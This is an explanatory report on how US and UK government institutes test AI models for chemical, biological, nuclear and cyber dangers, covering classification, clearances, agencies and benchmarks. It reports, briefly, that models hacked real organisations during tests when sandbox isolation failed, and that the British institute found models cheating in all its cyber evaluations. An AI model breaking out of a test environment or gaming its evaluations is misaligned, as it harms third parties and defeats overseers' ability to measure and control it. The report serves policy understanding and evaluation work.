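# Classified threat information and security clearances in joint US–UK government testing of AI models

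## What are government model tests, classified information and security clearances?

A government model test is an examination of an advanced AI model by scientists who work for a state rather than for the model's developer. The model is the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot. The United States and Britain each have a small public body that runs these tests. Both mainly test whether a model could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a cyber attack. A test done before the developer releases the model is called a pre-deployment test.

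Part of what governments know about such weapons and attacks is classified information, which a government has formally marked as secret because its disclosure would damage national security. To see it, a person needs a security clearance, which is a government's decision, after vetting, that the person may receive secrets up to a stated level. A joint test by two countries has to bring together a model, classified information and a group of experts, and different parties may hold the right to use each of them.

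### How a test works

The simplest method is a benchmark, a fixed list of questions that testers put to every model so they can compare the scores. Scale AI, which builds data sets and tests for AI developers, worked with the American testing centre on a benchmark called DualChem and published it in autumn 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it consists of 600 chemistry questions, chosen by experts, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same procedure could yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which generally got about half the questions right. The best got about 67 per cent. Models that flagged a question as possibly dual-use mostly answered it anyway.

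Testers use such scores to estimate uplift, the amount of help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. The estimate is indirect because a correct written answer does not show that a novice could carry out the procedure. Scale keeps the questions private because a model that was trained on them can score well without having the skill.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. They question the model at length, follow up on its answers and look for ways around its refusals, which a fixed list of questions cannot do. They must know the subject well enough to notice when a harmless-looking answer supplies a missing step. CAISI, as the American centre was known until autumn 2026, finds much of this expertise in other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government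 Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department with its National Security Agency, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies took part. Their remit includes nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

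Simulated tasks go further by letting the model act. In a cyber test, for example, testers build a practice network, give the model an intruder's tools and record how far it gets. The practice network has to be isolated from real systems, but in 2026 this isolation sometimes failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* refers to a series of cases in which models hacked real organisations, including governments, during testing.

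Cyber evaluations also allow comparisons over time. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Whichever of these methods testers use, a finished model will refuse many dangerous requests, and they can't tell from a refusal whether it could have answered. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can use these versions to measure what the model is able to do, and the ordinary version to measure how well the safeguards hold. Developers have good reason to guard the versions without full safeguards closely.

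### The two institutes

In November 2023, around the time of Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the UK and US governments each announced a testing body called the AI Safety Institute. The UK put its institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US put its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The two governments signed a memorandum on joint work in 2024.

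Both bodies changed their names in 2025. In February the British body became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and ministers presented the change as a turn towards crime and national security. In June the American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The American announcement was more political. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. CAISI's duties changed less than the language. It was to be industry's main point of contact in government and to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to assess adversaries' AI systems and resist foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome.

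CAISI's task is to lead *unclassified* evaluations and to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests. According to the announcement of May 2026, its agreements with developers also "support testing in classified environments". CAISI therefore has a part in classified work, but its published mandate does not put it in charge of that work.

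The American centre now has a third name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* describes the change as procedural rather than substantive in the near term. CAISI has since become NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with almost the same list of duties. Documents from June 2025 to September 2026 call it CAISI.

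The place of both bodies in government has shifted. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that on 22 July 2026 the British government broke up the science department and announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government. In Washington, the move towards the White House has been less formal. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials of the centre would, under a plan, answer to two White House officials, the director of science and technology policy and the national cyber director. In November, an Associated Press story carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026) reported, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear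 that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps more money.

Money is a constraint on the American side. The US centre is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the fuller text of the same story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The British institute says it has over 100 technical staff. The United States has most of the leading Western developers but the smaller civilian testing institute. The laboratories and intelligence agencies that join American tests have their own budgets.

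As of November 2026, neither institute had a general legal power to make a developer hand over a model. For Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November, explicitly lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. It adds that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the company and the state disagree about a model's safety. The committee wants legislation in the next parliamentary session and, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a new regulator separate from the institute.

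Ministers had promised in October to legislate wherever necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. Even a new law might have limited effect, because most advanced models come from firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, as the committee points out.

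For the United States, the evidence comes from the government's own descriptions of its arrangements. NIST still says that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works with developers through voluntary agreements. The White House framework for testing advanced models, finalised on 3 August 2026, is also voluntary (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CAISI has nonetheless had considerable access to models. By May 2026, when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models.

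### Levels of classification

Governments classify information by the harm its disclosure could cause. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets the US levels, and the Government Security Classifications Policy, which took effect in 2014, sets the UK levels.

| Country | Level | Harm that disclosure could cause |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Confidential | Damage to national security |
| United States | Secret | Serious damage to national security |
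| United States | Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage to national security |
| United Kingdom | OFFICIAL | No more than moderate damage; covers most everyday government work |
| United Kingdom | SECRET | A threat to life, or serious damage to security, international relations or the fight against serious crime |
| United Kingdom | TOP SECRET | Widespread loss of life, or a threat to the security or economic wellbeing of the country or its allies |

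The top two levels of the American and British classification systems match fairly well, but the lowest levels do not. An American official who marks a paper Confidential has decided that its release would harm national security, and anything that doesn't meet that threshold is unclassified. The British OFFICIAL level has no such threshold. It covers routine letters and budgets as well as more delicate papers, to which officials add the marking SENSITIVE. Britain dropped its Confidential level in 2014, so it no longer has a level with the same name as the American one.

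The American order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a private company's model does not become classified merely because it is dangerous. The notable exception is nuclear weapons information, which a separate law governs.

Not all unpublished material is classified. The White House has not disclosed the text of its August framework, the testing metrics or the date companies will begin using it, but nothing in Wang's report indicates that the framework is classified. Scale withholds its chemistry questions for a scientific reason. A clearance alone would not entitle anyone to read the material in either case.

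### Clearance, need to know and secure rooms

The American order sets three conditions for access to classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible, and this finding is the clearance. The person must also have signed a non-disclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that a specific official task requires that specific information. Britain also requires a need to know on top of its own vetting. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not by itself entitle a cyber specialist to read a file on biological weapons, and some members of an evaluation team may be unable to discuss their results with one another even if everyone on the team holds the same clearance.

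People with security clearances may handle classified information only in approved places. Officials read and discuss the most sensitive intelligence in specially built rooms, called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) in the United States, and leave their phones outside. Classified files travel only on networks separate from the public internet, with different networks for different classification levels.

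These rules complicate the testing of AI models. Most leading models run in the data centres of their developers or of cloud companies, and users' questions travel there over the internet. A tester who typed a classified question into an ordinary chatbot would be sending a secret to a company's computers. Testers therefore have to use a model running inside the secure network or keep classified information out of their questions. Even when a model assembles an answer wholly from public sources, a tester's note that the answer is correct can confirm something the government keeps secret.

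NIST announced that CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, so the first solution is open to American testers. The announcement does not specify how many of the more than 40 evaluations took place in those environments.

### Threat secrets, company secrets and access limits

Secrecy about weapons is one of several barriers that can prevent a tester from accessing a model, and accounts of joint testing easily confuse it with two others. Suppose a British biologist is to join an American test of an unreleased model.

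The test may draw on American intelligence about a foreign weapons programme. This is a threat secret, which belongs to the government that holds it. To see it, the biologist needs three things that even a cooperative developer cannot provide: a clearance that the US government will accept, a need to know, and a US decision to release this particular material to Britain.

The developer also has confidential information, including the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model), the design of its safeguards, and sometimes the existence of a new model. Contracts and trade secret law protect this information, and the company can share it with anyone it likes, within the law. A Top Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to see it. NIST announced that its evaluations had covered unreleased models but did not name them, and commercial confidentiality alone is enough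 to explain that.

An access limit is a legal or governmental bar on who may use the model. It may depend on where a person works or whether they are a foreign national, which in American rules means someone who is not a US citizen. Such a bar can apply even when nothing in the test is secret. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from new frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and the British institute had to stop testing them. By 12 October it was testing again, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) attributed the new round of evaluations to work with the developers and the US government. During the block, a British tester with the highest clearance and the developer's full consent would still have had no lawful way to run the model.

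## Why do tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers need secret knowledge?

Testers can write many questions about dangerous subjects from textbooks and journals alone. Secret knowledge helps them choose which attackers and routes to a weapon to worry about, write the tasks, judge whether an answer is correct, and judge how much a correct answer would help an attacker. How much they need it depends on the field. In nuclear weapons, they can hardly mark the answers without it. In cyber, a computer can usually show whether an attack worked, so secret knowledge matters mainly for interpreting the result.

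### Where secrets enter a test

No institute can test a model against every possible attacker. A student working alone, a well-funded terrorist group and a state laboratory need different kinds of help, and each could take several routes to a weapon. Intelligence agencies know something about who has tried recently, and how. Testers without that intelligence must rely on published cases. The government may choose the subject even when a test is unclassified. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that when the company asked where to begin, the US centre chose chemistry, and the DualChem benchmark followed.

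To write a useful task, a tester has to know where real projects fail. Suppose that most past attempts to make a certain weapon failed late in the work. High scores on questions about the early stages would then have little to do with the danger. A specialist who has read the classified files on those attempts can write a task about the stage where they failed. But the task may have to be treated as secret too, because it hints at which stage that was.

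Testers mostly can't check answers about weapons of mass destruction by experiment, as scientists normally would. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, warns that researchers who study AI help with weapons development may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Even publishing the results carries the same risk. Testers therefore have to rely on records of past government experiments, some of which are still secret. A tester who knows only the open literature would give full marks to an answer that repeats a published method, even if a weapons laboratory once tried the method and abandoned it. They might also reject an unfamiliar answer that a colleague with a security clearance would recognise as sound.

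A correct answer matters if it removes an obstacle that the attacker could not easily have got round without the model. To judge this, a tester needs to know about the attacker as well as the science. In an October national security memorandum, the White House (2024) directed the Department of Homeland Security to supply "threat and risk information" on chemical and biological weapons, and to help other agencies interpret the results of classified tests. Models are poor at assessing what matters. In Scale's chemistry tests, their ratings of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts'.

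### How open material becomes secret

A list of test questions can be classified even if every question came from a public source. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that no single item reveals, and that connection meets the usual standard of damage to national security. For example, if a list has forty questions about one obscure stage of a process and two about everything else, a reader can tell which stage worries the government.

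Marked answers reveal more, since a mark can confirm a secret. Results broken down by step can be even more harmful, because they would show an attacker where to rely on the model and where to look for a human expert.

Advanced AI makes secret information harder to protect. The White House wrote in its 2024 memorandum that AI systems had already extracted "previously inaccessible insight from redacted and anonymized data", and it told the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to consider the consequences for declassification. An official who blacks out the sensitive lines of a test report can no longer assume that the remaining lines are harmless. The White House also called for safeguards to prevent outsiders from mistaking an evaluation or simulation for work on an offensive weapon.

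This caution makes it harder for outside scientists to judge the risk. Bengio and colleagues found that evaluators publish chemical and biological results in varying detail and sometimes withhold them because they are sensitive. They could not say whether existing evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk, partly because evaluators generally test one tool at a time, while a real project might use several.

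### The four fields compared

The table shows where the secrets are and which bodies hold most of them, but these bodies do not necessarily share them with testers.

| Field | Mostly open | Mostly secret | Main US holders | Main UK holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Reactor physics, medical uses, general principles of weapons | Weapon design, and whether a given answer about it is right | National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, and its laboratories | Ministry of Defence and AWE, which designs and builds its warheads |
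| Chemical | Most synthesis and toxicology | Technical records of past programmes, failed attempts, current intentions | Defense Department, Department of Homeland Security, intelligence agencies | Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) at Porton Down, intelligence agencies |
| Biological | Most microbiology, genetics and laboratory methods | The same kinds of record as in chemistry | The same bodies as in chemistry | The same bodies as in chemistry |
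| Cyber | Published software flaws, common tools and techniques | Undisclosed flaws, attackers' methods, the state of defences | National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its National Cyber Security Centre |

In the nuclear field, the correct answers to test questions are largely secret. American law treats information about weapon design as Restricted Data, which is classified from the moment it exists. A physicist without a clearance can write a question about a weapon but can't confidently mark the answer. Anthropic, whose Claude models the NNSA has red-teamed, acknowledges that a private company would struggle to evaluate these risks alone.

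The White House divided the work accordingly in 2024. It asked the US institute to run its own voluntary tests of whether AI models could help with cyber attacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It gave nuclear and radiological testing to the NNSA, which was to develop facilities for tests "using restricted data and relevant classified threat information".

Chemists and biologists publish most of their science because medicine, farming and industry depend on it, so a specialist without a clearance can mark most of a model's answers. The knowledge governments keep secret is closer to experience than to theory. Both countries once had chemical and biological weapons programmes, and their agencies have studied those of other states and of terrorist groups. Their records of failed attempts are valuable, since a person who knows which published methods lead nowhere can save months of work.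 Governments also keep what they know about a group's intentions secret, because revealing its plans may reveal how they found out. Bengio and colleagues note that relevant data is often classified, particularly when it concerns the use of AI by states.

Governments have more evidence from the field about chemical weapons than about biological ones, because armies have used chemical weapons within living memory and biological attacks have been rarer. More of the secret record on biological weapons concerns weapons that nobody used, so it is a weaker guide to what would work. But AI evaluators have paid less attention to chemistry than to biology, according to Bengio and colleagues, so they have fewer open results on chemistry to compare with the secret ones.

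Cyber secrets go out of date faster than chemical, biological or nuclear ones. An undisclosed vulnerability, a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about, loses most of its value once the maker repairs it. An agency that holds a stock of such flaws can check whether a model has found one independently, which an outside tester couldn't do. Agencies also watch how foreign hackers work and can compare a model's methods with those of the hackers. The NSA has a key role in the US government's voluntary testing programme, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

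Weaknesses in a country's defences are also secret, and a model can find them. In June, a US official speaking anonymously described a test in which Anthropic and American intelligence agencies ran the company's Mythos model against highly sensitive government systems. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), the model identified vulnerabilities within hours, but the official added that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had given a more alarming account at a hearing. Citing the general who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, he said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Finding a weakness is very different from breaking in, and the public can't tell which account is more accurate. The NSA declined to comment, and the details would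 be useful to an attacker.

### Proxy tests and an invented example

When testers can't examine a dangerous skill directly, they often use a proxy test, an unclassified test of a similar but harmless skill. Bengio and colleagues give synthesising pharmaceuticals and culturing low-risk bacteria as examples. A proxy works if a model that helps with the harmless task would help about as much with the dangerous one. To check this, testers need to know what makes the dangerous task difficult, which governments often keep secret.

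In an invented example, Model A correctly answers 70 of 100 open questions about a type of weapon. Cleared experts know that only 20 of the questions test the hard steps, and the model answers 4 of those correctly. Its other 66 correct answers cover information that an attacker could easily look up. Model B correctly answers only 30 of the 100 questions, but 16 of those test the hard steps.

| Invented model | All 100 questions | The 20 hard steps | The other 80 |
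|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 4 | 66 |
| B | 30 | 16 | 14 |

Model A looks more than twice as dangerous as Model B on the open score, but Model B answers four times as many questions about the steps that matter. A government that relied on the open score might delay the release of A and let B through. A developer could produce a model like B by training it on a narrow specialist literature and neglecting the basics.

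None of the 100 questions is secret by itself, but the list of the 20 that matter is secret because publishing it would show people the difficult parts of the weapon.

The score on the hard steps also needs interpretation, because steps in a real project depend on one another. The four that Model B fails could stop the whole project, or an attacker could pay someone to do them. The cleared experts may also be wrong about which steps are hard. Their knowledge comes from programmes that used older equipment, and intelligence about current programmes can be badly mistaken. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British intelligence agencies judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Few people are allowed to see a secret assessment, so an error in it can go uncorrected for longer than one in a published test.

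Open statistics can recover part of what the experts know. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American institute RAND, applied item response theory to biology benchmarks. This method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The study found that many questions no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that people *theorise* are relevant to real risks. Open analysis can thus find the questions that are hard for models, but it can't confirm that the same questions are hard for someone making a weapon.

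### What open tests have found

Governments have learned a good deal from open tests, including how misleading some other open tests were. This suggests that secret knowledge is not essential.

The best example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues), a laboratory trial published in February 2026. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

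The five tasks were a proxy for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The main question was how many people would complete all three.

Only four people with AI models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of their users succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, and had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored.

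Benchmarks had suggested a larger effect. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 per cent of experts in a written test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. In the laboratory, novices often failed to get accurate help from such models, which frequently proposed wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The written test was a poor guide to what beginners could do. The researchers discovered this without classified information, using a laboratory and participants willing to spend eight weeks in it.

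The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models tested are also more than a year old.

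Hong and colleagues left out several parts of a real project, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks. Another open study could include some of these, but no open study could establish whether the chosen tasks are the ones that have stopped actual weapons programmes, or whether any group is now attempting this route. Even this open trial relied on people whose job is to know what should stay private. National security experts sat on its advisory board, and they and other specialists advised on the design, assessed the risks of publication and approved it.

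For cyber testing, Britain's AISI has built a practice network called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. AISI later reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second network that no earlier model had completed.

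Testers can score this kind of test without secret information. They can see whether the model controls the network at the end, and the number of steps it completed measures partial success. AISI could therefore conclude from an open exercise that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. Its practice networks had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI still listed these features as missing in July 2026. Closing most of this gap takes money and effort rather than secret knowledge. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that realistic tests now probably need live defenders, who make a test more complex and expensive and whose skill affects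 the result. Private firms have begun to test tougher targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but made no successful attack on a fully hardened one.

A smaller part of cyber testing depends on secret knowledge. Only the operators of a particular military or government network know how closely a company's well-defended test network resembles theirs. Outsiders can measure how quickly a model breaks in, but they need secret intelligence to know whether a hostile state's own staff can already do so faster.

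How much governments need secret knowledge depends partly on whom they fear. Novices mostly face ordinary beginners' problems, which an open trial can measure. A state programme has trained staff and equipment, and its remaining problems may be ones that only other weapons programmes have met. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether AI mainly enables novices or makes existing experts more efficient. For biology, larger open trials would answer much of the question if novices are the main concern, but more of the answer lies in classified files if experts are. Testing for nuclear dangers requires classified files in either case, because nobody can otherwise be sure that the model's answers are right.

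## How do the two governments run tests that use classified knowledge?

The United States divides this work among several agencies. Since June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, has been responsible for deciding which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to need a special review. Britain does most of its testing in one civilian institute, which recruits from the intelligence agencies and asks them for help. The American system's structure is easier to describe than the British one because presidents have set out much of it in public orders, though the tests themselves are secret.

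### The 2024 division of work

President Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 made the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, the developers' main contact in government. It told the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. It assigned the classified work mainly to agencies that already held the relevant classified information. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how far a model could help with cyber attacks. The NNSA had the same deadline to develop classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological risks from models.

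Classified testing for chemical and biological weapons was further behind, and in 2024 it was still at the planning stage. Biden asked the Energy and Homeland Security departments and the institute to produce, within 180 days, a plan for future classified evaluations. The Energy Department was then to start a pilot project offering experts and facilities for such tests.

A company may find it easier to give an unreleased model to a standards agency than to an intelligence service, but the intelligence services and weapons laboratories have the classified files and secure rooms. When these agencies divide the work, the results end up in different places. An official at the civilian institute might see that a model did poorly on unclassified questions and never learn that it did well on the few that matter to a weapons laboratory.

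It is uncertain how far the memorandum is still binding. Biden issued it under his 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Three days later, Trump ordered a review of everything officials had done under that order. Neither step cancelled the memorandum. Trump's order of June 2026 covers some of the same subjects but does not cite or repeal it.

### TRAINS and the agreements with developers

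NIST announced the TRAINS Taskforce on 20 November 2024 to put the policy in Biden's memorandum into practice, with the institute as chair. The member agencies develop new benchmarks together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. They also lend technical infrastructure, so a small civilian centre can use it without building its own secret laboratory. The Trump administration kept the taskforce and enlarged it, although NIST's account of the expansion does not name the agencies that joined later.

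The taskforce also needs models to test, and CAISI gets them through voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST says it renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Under the agreements, evaluators from across government can take part in tests and send their findings back through TRAINS.

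Microsoft told Reuters that it would develop shared data sets and testing workflows with US government scientists. Britain's AISI announced a similar agreement with Microsoft the same day. Each government can test Microsoft's models under its own agreement, but neither agreement by itself entitles one government to see the other's results.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but these appear to include assessments of models already on sale, so not all of them were pre-deployment tests.

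To test a model in a classified environment, someone has to install it there. A few days before CAISI's announcement, the Pentagon said that seven AI companies had agreed to deploy their systems on its classified networks. Those deployments are for military work, but they may make testing easier, because testers could use a copy that is already installed. Anthropic was not among the seven, because of a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. By June, however, intelligence agencies were running its Mythos model against secret government systems.

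### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its third section creates a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, but the process doesn't cover chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Three departments must build the benchmark together: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult the White House and, through the director of NIST, the Commerce Department. They must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

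The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, but must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. NIST has a say in building the test, but the NSA doesn't have to consult it about a result, and the order never mentions CAISI. The president thus gave the most important cyber judgement to an intelligence agency within a few weeks of CAISI's new agreements.

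The order asks officials to design a voluntary framework with developers for covered models. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the stated purposes are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies.

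Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public release. News reports often shorten this to 30 days before release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public launch. If the partners receive the model only a day before the public does, the government's access could begin only 31 days before the public launch.

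The period was a compromise. A rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the consultations.

Nothing in the section of Trump's order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or release a covered model before the government finishes testing it. The order doesn't prevent Congress from creating a licence later. It also creates no legally enforceable rights against the government, so a company that objects to its designation can't use the order to challenge it in court.

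### What followed the deadline

The departments had 60 days, until 1 August, to finish both the voluntary framework and the classified benchmark. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete, and an official said it had been ready on schedule, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. No public statement shows that the agencies had finished the benchmark by the deadline.

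Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished.

| Part of the system | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The executive order | Public |
| Benchmark tasks | Classified |
| Threshold for a covered model | Classified |
| Voluntary framework | Unclassified, but shown only to selected companies |
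| Criteria for trusted partners | None published |

The available information about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. The White House held a staff-level meeting with companies on 4 August. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the review, the models would stay in high-security storage, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit near-final models rather than early versions.

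Testing a nearly finished model shows testers more accurately what the public will get, but leaves the developer less time to fix a serious problem. Leading open models trail closed ones by only a few months in cyber capabilities, so a capability that brings a closed model under review could soon appear in an open model that falls outside the framework.

The order does not mention foreign governments, and the leaked accounts do not settle their position. Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear in August whether any could become a trusted partner. The British government did not respond to Axios's questions, and the European Union declined to comment. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American authorities had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI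 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

CAISI's publications have also become scarcer, but the reason is disputed. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) claimed in June that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told the centre to stop until they had carried out the order. The Standing is a little-known website and weak evidence, partly because it says CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations, whereas NIST says only that CAISI had completed that many. Publication also did not stop altogether. In July the British institute released a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

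### How the British institute draws on intelligence and defence bodies

Britain has published no counterpart to the American order that assigns classified tests to named agencies. Its institute relies instead on staff and partners. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express, describes employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including former weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. The institute also works with the national security agencies to identify new threats.

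The institute's links with the intelligence agencies have extended to its leadership. Adam Beaumont, who was leading the institute in December 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, according to *AI Security Institute*, an online encyclopedia entry. By September 2026 Henry de Zoete was director. A former intelligence officer knows what to ask the agencies and whom to approach, but he has no right to take their classified information to a new job.

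The clearest working relationship is with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps British organisations defend their networks. The two bodies have published joint work on how to report weaknesses in AI safeguards and how defenders can use advanced models. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in October 2026 ministers asked both bodies, and the department that had taken over cyber policy, to develop ways to contain incidents caused by AI agents.

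Less is public about the institute's links with defence and the police. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would work with the defence laboratory Dstl to assess the risks of advanced AI. Dstl holds much of the country's expertise in chemical and biological defence, so it is the natural partner for tests in those fields. Ministers did not explain how a Dstl scientist would contribute to a particular test, or whether the institute's staff would see Dstl's secret records. They also announced a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

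AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to bring national security information into their tests. This suggests that secret or sensitive knowledge informs its work, but it doesn't indicate how often or at what level of classification.

### What the institute publishes and withholds

The institute publishes far more about its tests than its American counterpart does. Its output in 2026 included software that other testers can use and an admission that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. In October it reported on whether filtering a biological model's training data works as a safeguard and whether AI agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information, both subjects close to weapons risks.

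A cyber test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released on 1 December shows how much detail it is willing to publish. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the institute built a practice network called Zero Energy with the American security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC helped review its defences. The network belonged to an invented company doing sensitive research. Models started with a connection to it but no password, and had to gain control of the research systems. The builders had not planted a route for them to find.

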